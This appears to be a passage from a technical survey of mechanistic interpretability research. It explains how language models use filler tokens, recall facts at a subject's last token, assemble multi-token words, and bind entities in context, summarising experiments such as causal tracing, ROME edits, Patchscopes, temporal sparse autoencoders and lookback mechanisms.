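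They then tested whether the model uses these values. In pairs of problems that differed only in the intermediate variable, they copied the keys and values for the filler positions from the first problem to the second. The first problem's answer rose from about rank 236 to rank 15 among the possible next tokens. The model's answer changed in 35 percent of cases, but it became the first problem's answer in only 6 percent. The filler positions therefore affect the answer but are not its only source.

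A second test, on questions about the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, showed that the effect depends on particular positions. For the first atomic number, copying only the 12 filler positions where the lens could often read it had 93 percent of the effect of copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had little effect.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that filler helped many of 13 recent models, but not all. On four-digit multiplication, it raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8 to 81.8 percent, while GLM-5 did not improve significantly. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable because that model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions, and discarding those replies may have left mostly easier problems.

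Some of the benefit of filler tokens may come from something other than computation on the question. On multiplication without worked examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's score from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. The model still scored 60.7 percent when the filler could not attend to anything before it, and so could not have worked on the problem. Adding tokens also shifts positions and redistributes attention, and either change might help.

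Baherwani and colleagues did find information about the answer in the filler on a different task, counting the variables in a piece of code. A list of animal names helped Qwen3-235B more than a list of Fibonacci numbers. Copying the animal names' hidden states into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered more than 90 percent of the difference when done across the whole filler in an early layer, but copying a single position recovered nothing useful. Similarly, probes trained on the average over all the animal names predicted the answer with up to 70 percent accuracy, where chance was 20 percent, but a probe on any single filler position found no meaningful signal.

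## Recalling a fact from the subject's tokens

Llama-3-8B can add 42, 20 and 15 by sending the three numbers to the last prompt token and adding them there. Recalling a fact works differently. Experiments since 2022 indicate that a model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" does much of the lookup at the last token of "Space Needle", several positions before it has to answer.

### Corrupting the subject and restoring one state

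The first strong evidence came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. For causal tracing, they corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced the Space Needle prompt, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then repeat the noisy run with one hidden state restored from the clean run, at position i and layer l. The indirect effect (IE) of that state is the amount of probability it restores:

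IE(i, l) = P(Seattle | noisy subject, h(i, l) restored) − P(Seattle | noisy subject)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27 to about 8 percent, a drop of 18.6 points. Restoring the original states in either of two regions recovered much of the lost probability. One region was the last prompt token in the upper layers, as expected, since the model predicts from there. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers. In the Space Needle prompt this is "le", because the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two. Restoring a single state at this position, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop.

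Most of the effect at the last subject token came from MLPs. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighboring layers there recovered 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last prompt token, attention mattered more. The researchers also restored a state at the last subject token while holding the later MLPs at that position at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. A low-layer state at "le" apparently identifies the landmark, but the middle MLPs must process it before it helps produce "Seattle".

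These are averages, and the last subject token isn't always the important one. When the model had to name the company behind Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi".

How sharply the effect concentrates in certain layers also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak near layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, though they don't dismiss results from noise. Since they restored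 only one position, their comparison doesn't show whether the last subject token matters more than other tokens.

Both kinds of corruption are also limited because patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two runs (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). Causal tracing corrupts the subject and leaves "is in the city of" intact, so it reveals little about how the model determines that the next word should be a city.

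### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues filled this gap with attention knockout, which needs no noise. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and blocked the last prompt token from attending to the subject in several neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "is in the city of", lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt. The last prompt token therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

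To find out what the subject's state contains by then, the researchers applied the logit lens at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out common words, they measured the share of these that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50 percent, far above the share at the last prompt token. Switching off the MLPs in ten early layers at the last subject token reduced the share there by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

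Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment. When the subject comes first, the model almost inevitably retrieves more than it needs, because causal attention gives it no access at "le" to the later words that indicate the city is needed.

The model then has to pick out one attribute. The researchers applied the lens to what each attention sublayer adds at the last prompt token. For 68.2 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one layer's addition had the model's eventual answer as its top token. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this share to 30.2 percent. At the last subject token, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention does more than copy an answer that is already on top. In 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked the subject to the answer, so some of the knowledge enters on the way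 to the final position.

Both the token lists and the ranks depend on the logit lens, which is only approximate in early layers. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once so that less information could get past the knockout.

### The view from the last prompt token

Suppose a researcher applies the logit lens only at "of". They would see "Seattle" emerge in the upper layers and could identify the attention heads that put it there. But they would miss the work of the early MLPs at "le", and might wrongly conclude that the model retrieves the city in the upper layers. They would also miss the other facts about the Space Needle that the model retrieved but did not need. If the model gave a wrong answer, it would be hard to tell whether it never retrieved the city at "le" or retrieved it but failed to extract it.

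The final position can still reveal a good deal. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct questions like "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and studied only the last prompt token, after the chat template. They compared its hidden state with the state for the same question about China. From the difference they removed two directions that represent the continent, and a third related to choosing between items in a prompt. This left a direction r for which country the question is about. They then reversed the state along r:

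h′ = h − 2αr

Here α is the state's coordinate along r, measured from the midpoint between the Kenya and China states. The researchers compared such reversals with random changes of equal size across 24 country pairs. Reversing the direction changed both the answer and the continent information in later layers, as long as that information was still forming. So the final position holds a representation of the request that influences which fact later appears there.

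The researchers neither edited nor recorded the states at "Kenya", so their experiment cannot show how much the model had already retrieved at the country's name. The two continent directions may also miss some of what the state holds about the continent, in which case r itself could carry part of the answer. Results also differed between models. In related experiments with two countries per question, the request direction had no sustained effect in Llama.

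### Newer models

Work on models newer than GPT-2 XL and GPT-J has mostly confirmed that the subject's tokens matter, but there is less agreement on which components recall the fact. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The early layers at the last subject token mattered in all four families. In most GPT and Llama models, the MLPs had the largest effects, as in the earlier work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had large effects.

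Two follow-up tests gave conflicting evidence about attention. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the most important attention layer in its corrupted state reduced the tracing effect by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the most important MLP layer. But when the researchers set attention outputs to zero in five early layers at a time, the model's top predictions contained far fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. However, early attention also combines the pieces of a name at its last token, and disrupting this step would damage recall wherever the model stores the fact. Meng and colleagues had suggested something similar to explain why early attention mattered more in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL.

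Information also flows from the subject to the final position in newer models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured large attention contributions from the subject's tokens to the last prompt token in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found two active regions in every language model it tested, the entity's tokens in early layers and the last token in middle and late layers. In LLaVA models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, only the late region was active when a picture showed the entity. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used both regions for pictures too. A study of the last token alone would have found an active region in all of these models and missed the difference between them.

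### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues also used their traces to decide where to edit a model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one MLP weight matrix W. With k as the MLP's internal vector for the subject at its last token, and v as an output vector that leads the model to answer "Paris", the new matrix Ŵ has to satisfy

Ŵk = v

while changing the output for other inputs as little as possible. ROME worked well, and the researchers took this as support for the idea that middle MLPs store facts.

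Hase and colleagues tested whether the layers that matter in a trace are also the best ones to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and tried editing each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Tracing was hardly more useful for other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it.

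This is a serious objection to using traces to choose a layer, and it means that a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stores the fact where the edit was made. It casts less doubt on the importance of the subject's last token. Hase and colleagues themselves note that ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another, though they would want a fact-by-fact test to confirm this.

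Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer one explanation for the mismatch in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the states at the name after a given layer, so that all higher layers received the same states, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German". For most facts, this was in the early to middle layers. They then tried to skip layers below that point by inserting the states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They counted a layer as necessary if the model had to process Merkel's name there to still answer "German".

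Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. In the paper's illustration, the name only has to pass through layers 4 and 8. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper and longer. If the subject's state has to go through several steps, an edit at any of them could change the answer, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues propose that this is why edits succeed in layers where traces show little.

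### Questions with two steps

Some questions require two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono, without writing Lennon's name. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six models in *Hopping Too Late*. They excluded questions that a model could still answer with the song or the word "performer" removed, since it might be guessing.

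They used Patchscopes to read the hidden states at two positions, the last token of "Imagine" and the last prompt token, "is". Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a second prompt, which leads the model to name and describe whatever the state represents. The first three columns of results cover questions that the model answered correctly. They give the share of cases in which the entity was readable, with the average layer where it first appeared in parentheses. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong although it knew both facts separately.

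| Model (layers) | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) | 57% | 58% |
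| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) | 63% | 62% |

In every model, Lennon became readable at "Imagine" five to eleven layers before he did at "is". The intermediate entity is often readable at the final position too, so an analysis restricted to that position would miss more about when the model finds Lennon than about whether it does. It could even suggest the wrong order, because in three of the four Llama models, Ono was readable at "is" slightly earlier on average than Lennon was, though these averages cover different sets of questions. Only the readings at "Imagine" show that the model usually finds Lennon well before it finds Ono.

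The second step therefore has to use the upper layers, which may lack the fact it needs. To test this, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it passed through some of the layers twice. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers, as the last two columns show. Patching at the final position worked about as well as patching at "Imagine", and somewhat better in the Llama models.

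These rates are best cases, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. The researchers say back-patching is not yet practical for answering questions, because nobody knows in advance which combination will work. But the results do show that many of these failures happen even though the model has the necessary facts and could use them with more layers.

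*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the same order for two-step questions. It found the intermediate entity at the first relation's token by layer 5, and the final answer began to rise at the second relation's token only above that layer.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in longer chains, using Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For four-step questions in Llama, the final answer first became readable at the last prompt token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. The model apparently doesn't complete each step before starting the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many possible entities at several positions at once, and that later attention selects among them. They checked that the models could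 answer each step separately, but the models could still have guessed the final answer from the question's wording, so some of the early answers may be shortcuts of the kind that Biran and colleagues filtered out.

Whether these early answers influence the output depends on the model. In GPT-J, corrupting early-layer states at the last few prompt tokens did more damage than corrupting those at the subject, especially in longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the more capable model, the subject's states mattered much more.

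## Words, names and features that span several tokens

A model retrieves much of its information about a landmark or a person at the last token of the name, but it first has to recognize the name from its tokens. These tokens often mean nothing by themselves. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

The term "multi-token feature" covers things that behave quite differently. "Star Wars" spans two tokens, and the model represents the film mainly at "Wars". The topic of a biology article stays much the same over hundreds of tokens, so a researcher can read it at almost any of them. A third case is a list of words whose order follows a hidden map. Only the order reveals the map, so a researcher has to compare many positions to see it.

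### Losing "Star" at "Wars"

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested whether the hidden state at the last token of a name encodes the tokens before it. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe takes the hidden state at position t and predicts the token at position t + i, where i runs from −3 (three tokens back) to 1 (the next token).

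They then tested the probes on factual prompts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama 2. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers. A similar drop occurred at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia, but not at earlier tokens of the names.

In the first layers of a model processing the prompt "Star Wars was created by", a probe at "Wars" can usually recover the previous token, "Star". Some layers later it usually can't, while the state at "Wars" accumulates facts about the film. A researcher who reads only "Wars" in a middle layer could identify the film and conclude that the model has lost the word "Star". But "Star" is still readable at its own position, and later tokens can attend to it there.

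Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding such units in any text. For each token they measure how much probability the probes lose between layers 1 and 9:

δ(t, i) = P₁(token at t + i) − P₉(token at t + i)

For a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers every token in the sequence and the two tokens before each. A term is added if the erased token lies inside the sequence and subtracted if it lies outside. On Wikipedia text with Llama 2, 44.9 percent of the sequences this method recovered were multi-token words or names, but it found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the text. With Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times larger, only 5 percent of the recovered sequences were words or names, and many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure is clear on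 average, but it identifies individual words poorly.

### Assembling the word

Over roughly the same layers, the whole word becomes readable at its last token. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling tokens between words. In Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier told the two apart with up to 89 percent accuracy from the last token's state, but reached only 61 percent from the second-to-last token's (chance was 50 percent).

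They also applied Patchscopes to the last token's state, with a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out every token of the original word in 64 percent of cases. For 22.6 percent of the words, no layer worked.

This result limits what "erasure" can mean. If the model can write "un", "h" and "appiness" from the state at "appiness" alone, that state still determines the first two tokens. The probe for the previous token probably fails because the state now represents the word as a unit, which the model has to convert back into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues tested words, not names like "Star Wars", but the same may well be true of names.

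To find out where the whole word comes from, the researchers split single-token words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and looked for MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the full word. Removing these outputs, in about 5 percent of the layers, cut the share of words readable at the last token from 85 to 18 percent. This test is somewhat circular, because they used the logit lens both to select the outputs and to measure the effect of removing them. A second test avoided this problem by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Removing the matching MLP outputs lowered its accuracy from 88 to 41 percent, while removing random ones lowered it to 74 percent.

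Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, later traced the assembly to individual components. They too split words that normally have a token of their own, and measured the cosine similarity, two layers below the top, between the states at the last piece and at the intact word. The choice of split matters a lot. Llama 2 7B predicts nearly the same next tokens after "ad" + "vanced" as after "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word.

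The main experiment used pairs of splits that shared one piece. For example, "po" + "or" gives a good representation of "poor", but "err" + "or" gives a bad representation of "error". Both end in "or", so any difference between the two representations must come through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output at "or" from the first run to the second moved the result 53 percent of the way to "poor". For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying attention outputs closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53 percent. So attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece.

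In longer words, the middle tokens help pass the signal along. Corrupting their states reduced the similarity at the last token by up to 9 percent in three-token words and up to 21 percent in five-token words. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. The stages took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention access to relative distance, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

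The two groups disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the MLP output up from zero and found that similarity to the intact word rose smoothly, which they take as evidence against a discrete lookup. However, their method only works for words that have a single-token version, so it cannot test rare words and names, where a stored entry would be most useful.

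Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, cite this work as their reason for representing every word by its last token in a study of 25 models. In English, linear probes could identify grammatical form, such as past tense, with 90 to 100 percent accuracy in nearly every layer, while accuracy for the base word started at 80 to 100 percent and declined with depth. In Turkish, base-word accuracy fell from 95 to 25 percent. Turkish words often end in several suffixes, so the last token may contain little of the base word. Li and Subramani list the choice of token as a limitation, and without probing the word's other tokens, we can't tell how much of the decline it explains.

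### Letters at the word and at the answer

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, compared spelling information at a word's own tokens and at the last prompt token in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To measure what a model stores about a word regardless of any question, they probed the word in a neutral sentence, "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." They then probed the last prompt token of questions such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is".

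Simple facts about a word, such as its length or which letters it contains, help to guess its last letter. The researchers therefore reported how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of the best predictor using only such facts. The table gives these differences in accuracy (0.10 is ten percentage points), averaged over the 16 models, for prompts without worked examples.

| Property | Word's last token | Mean of word's tokens | Last prompt token, no question | Last prompt token, question |
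|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | +0.434 | +0.508 | +0.436 | +0.537 |
| Last letter | +0.314 | +0.177 | +0.115 | +0.356 |
| Most frequent letter | +0.135 | +0.165 | +0.084 | +0.283 |
| Word length | +0.003 | −0.048 | +0.029 | +0.193 |

Even within a word, the best representation to probe depends on the property. The last token is better for identifying the word's last letter, while the mean over its tokens is better for the first. Linear probes could barely recover a word's length from its own tokens, but they could recover it from the last prompt token after a question about length.

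Larger models tended to score higher at the last prompt token relative to the word, a trend the averages do not show. For the last letter, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored +0.307 at the word and +0.257 at the last prompt token. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored +0.344 at the word and +0.434 at the last prompt token. Across all 16 models, the last prompt token's score minus the word's score rose by 0.091 with each tenfold increase in parameters, and by 0.129 for the most frequent letter, while scores at the word did not reliably increase.

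Asking a question had a similar effect in the first quarter of the layers at every model size, but its effect in the later layers grew with size. For the last letter, about 70 percent of the effect depended on asking for that letter, since other questions about the word's spelling had much less effect. Someone who studied only the last prompt token could therefore conclude that larger models store more about spelling, when the increase comes mainly from their response to the question.

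Acharya and colleagues did not determine what produces this response. The model might compute the letter, combine information from several tokens, or convert stored information into a form that a linear probe can decode. They also did not separate single-token from multi-token words, so their results don't show whether erasure at a word's last token makes its spelling harder to find there.

### What sparse autoencoders assume

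Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. In the usual setup, which *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes for a different type of language model, every token position becomes a separate training example. The autoencoder turns the hidden state h(t) into a code z(t), with one number per feature, and rebuilds the state from it:

z(t) = σ(W_enc h(t) + b_enc)

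ĥ(t) = W_dec z(t) + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between h(t) and ĥ(t), added up over all positions, so shuffling the positions would not change the result. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the codes at different positions are statistically independent:

P(z(1), …, z(T)) = P(z(1)) × … × P(z(T))

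Attention puts context into the hidden state, so an ordinary autoencoder can have a feature for biology, but its training does not reward keeping that feature active from one token to the next. The assumption also fits real hidden states badly. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens' states could account for up to 80 percent of the variation in a state. The states also became more complex further into a text, while standard autoencoders are designed on the assumption that every position needs about the same number of features.

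### Features for properties that last

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, added such an incentive. They reserve 20 percent of the features for high-level content and train these to be similar at adjacent tokens. With z as the high-level part of the code, s as cosine similarity, and i and j as pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts, the added loss is

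−average over i of log [exp s(zᵢ(t), zᵢ(t−1)) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ(t), zⱼ(t−1))]

plus the same term with the two tokens swapped. The numerator rewards similar codes within a text. The denominator penalizes similar codes across texts, which prevents the features from being constant everywhere.

The researchers joined a passage of Newton, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita. The new features switched on and off near the boundaries between the texts, while the leading features of a standard autoencoder fluctuated from token to token throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, reconstructions from the new features explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with 75 and 76 percent for two standard designs.

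The loss rewards smoothness, so smoother features are expected. Better evidence is that probes trained on these features identified a question's subject clearly more accurately than probes trained on features from standard autoencoders. In a small model, replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on change lowered this accuracy by 7 points.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on such a loss. In standard autoencoders, the signal along a feature's direction persisted in the hidden states after the token that activated the feature, and it faded more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Adjacent tokens may still be the wrong unit for some concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that conceptual features often fire at scattered positions, and trains on the mean hidden state of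 a whole span instead.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also encode averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the chunk's own average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighboring chunk in the same document, which favors content the two chunks share over exact wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, 34.8 percent of a random sample of Mean-Chunk features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2 percent for a standard autoencoder. When the task was to find another passage from the same document with few words in common, Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for Temporal Sparse Autoencoders.

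The methods differed most on backtracking, where a model gives up one line of reasoning and tries another. Token-level features often respond to the word "wait", which also occurs in sentences that have nothing to do with reasoning. After the researchers removed such cue words, Mean-Chunk still detected 66 percent of the backtracking, while both token-level methods detected less than 5 percent. The drawback of averaging is that a chunk's code doesn't show where in the chunk something happened, and the average doesn't account for word order.

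### Features that exist only between positions

For a property that depends on order, Lubana and colleagues split each state into two parts:

h(t) = h_pred(t) + h_new(t)

An attention layer uses earlier positions to estimate the predictable part of each activation, and a standard sparse autoencoder encodes the remainder. Only the remainder has to be independent across positions.

Their clearest test uses a graph that the model cannot have learned in training. The researchers assigned ordinary words such as "apple" and "car" to the nodes of a small graph, then wrote down the words along a random walk of 500 tokens. Only the order of the words in this text shows which ones are neighbors. Given enough of the text, Gemma 2 2B predicts next words that are neighbors of the current word on the graph.

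When the researchers plotted the codes for many positions together, the predictable part reproduced the graph, while standard autoencoders and the new part recovered it only partially. They also replaced the last token's representation with that of another node. When they used the predictable part to do this, the model's next-word predictions changed as the graph would suggest for four of the nine nodes. The other codes did not produce this change for any node.

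The predictable code is harder to interpret because it is not sparse, so it doesn't provide a short list of features to name. It makes up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction by size but explains only 11 to 17 percent of the variance by itself, compared with about 65 percent for the new part. The method works best in middle layers. In a late layer of a Llama model, the new part came to dominate during training, perhaps because the model had already discarded context it no longer needed to predict the next token. Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard autoencoders may suit such layers better.

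## Tracking which object belongs to whom

A prompt might tell a short story, "Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee," then ask "What does Carla's cup contain?" and end with "Answer:". At the final colon, the last prompt token, the model has to produce the right one of the two drinks in the text. Researchers call this the binding problem. The answer isn't in the model's weights, as the city of the Space Needle is, because only the story links Carla to coffee. Because attention is causal, the model processes "coffee" without access to the question, so it has to store the link in a form that works for any question about the story.

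Experiments indicate that the link between Carla and the coffee stays at the words of the story until the question names Carla, and that "coffee" reaches the final position only in the later layers.

### Labels on names and objects

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add the same abstract label, a binding ID, to tokens that belong together. Bob and beer would get one label, and Carla and coffee another. With e as a name, a as the thing linked to it, and k as the number of the pair, the states are sums:

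state at the name = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

state at the linked word = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) depend only on the pair's number, so the second pair gets the same label whether it consists of Carla and coffee or two other words.

The researchers tested this in LLaMA-30b with stories in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the two labels from 500 samples, then swapped the labels on the countries by adding this difference to the states at "France" and subtracting it from those at "Thailand". If the model uses the labels to match people to countries, it should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. It did, and accuracy measured against the original story fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the labels on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets made the labels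 match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same size did not reduce accuracy.

Binding IDs encode more than a word's position. When the researchers altered the position signal in attention so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. Binding IDs also work across tasks. In stories with three pairs, the model was right 88 percent of the time with binding IDs estimated from the same task, 80 percent with those from a task about food, and 71 percent with those from a task about colored shapes, compared with 33 percent by chance.

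All these interventions changed states in the story, not in the question. They therefore show that the answer depends on labels at earlier positions, but not how the final position uses those labels. Models also don't always use such labels. In a multiple-choice task, the chat model Tulu-13b stored the link between an option and its letter directly at the end of the option's text.

### A lookup in two stages

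Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the information from the story to the final colon. Their stories resemble the one about Bob and Carla, but the questions are about what a character believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if the character neither filled the container nor saw the other character fill it. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and used 80 pairs of prompts per experiment.

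The labels in their account are ordering IDs, which mark a person, container or drink as the first or second of its kind. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) had found that a small part of the hidden state encodes this order and affects which words the model links.

Prakash and colleagues call the central operation a lookback. The model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, next to content that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention at the later token finds the address that matches the pointer, and copies the content stored with it. For Carla's cup, the steps are:

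1. In layers 20 to 34, the states at "Carla" and "cup" carry the labels "second person" and "second container".
2. The model copies these labels to "coffee", where they serve as the address. The content next to them is another label, "second drink". The researchers found both at the drink's token in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies the same two labels to those words, and from there to the final colon. They serve as the pointer.
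4. Attention at the colon matches the pointer to the address at "coffee" and copies the label "second drink". The colon still doesn't have the word itself.
5. A second lookback uses "second drink" as its pointer, finds the same label at "coffee", and copies the word to the colon between layers 52 and 56.

The clearest evidence comes from patching the colon. The researchers ran a second prompt with the same question but new drinks and the characters in reverse order, so Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the colon's state from this run into the original run. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", so the state already held the word. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. The copied state evidently held "first drink", and attention then retrieved the first drink of the original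 story.

Another experiment shows that the address and the pointer are copies of the same reference. Swapping the ordering IDs at the story's names and containers did not change the model's answer, because both copies changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the states at the drinks fixed, the addresses kept their old IDs, and the same swap made the model choose the other drink.

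Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. When Llama-3-70B was tested on BigToM, a set of more varied stories, the second lookback occurred at about the same depth, but the labels occupied different parts of the hidden state. A probe trained on one kind of story may therefore fail on another, even if the model uses the same procedure for both.

### A match between two positions

Each lookback depends on two hidden states at once. Let t be the final colon and s an earlier position. Leaving out normalization, an attention head in layer l+1 scores each earlier position by

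score(t, s) = [W_Q h(t, l)] · [W_K h(s, l)] / √d

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The query comes from the colon and the key from the earlier word, and the score is high when the two match.

Suppose the colon holds "second drink". If the state at "coffee" carries that label, the head retrieves "coffee". If the labels on the two drinks trade places, the same query retrieves "beer", although the vector at the colon has not changed. Conversely, the state at "coffee" is identical whether the question is about Carla's cup or Bob's bottle. The match is a relation between the two vectors, and neither contains it alone. (Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that the colon's state could still identify the whole text in principle, but this head reads it only through W_Q.)

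This can mislead researchers who patch one position at a time. Prakash and colleagues found an example in stories that state whether one character can see what the other does. They took states from a story where the character could see and patched them into a story where the character couldn't. Patching only the sentence about seeing changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of positions together did. They attribute this to each single patch leaving a new pointer with an old address, or the reverse.

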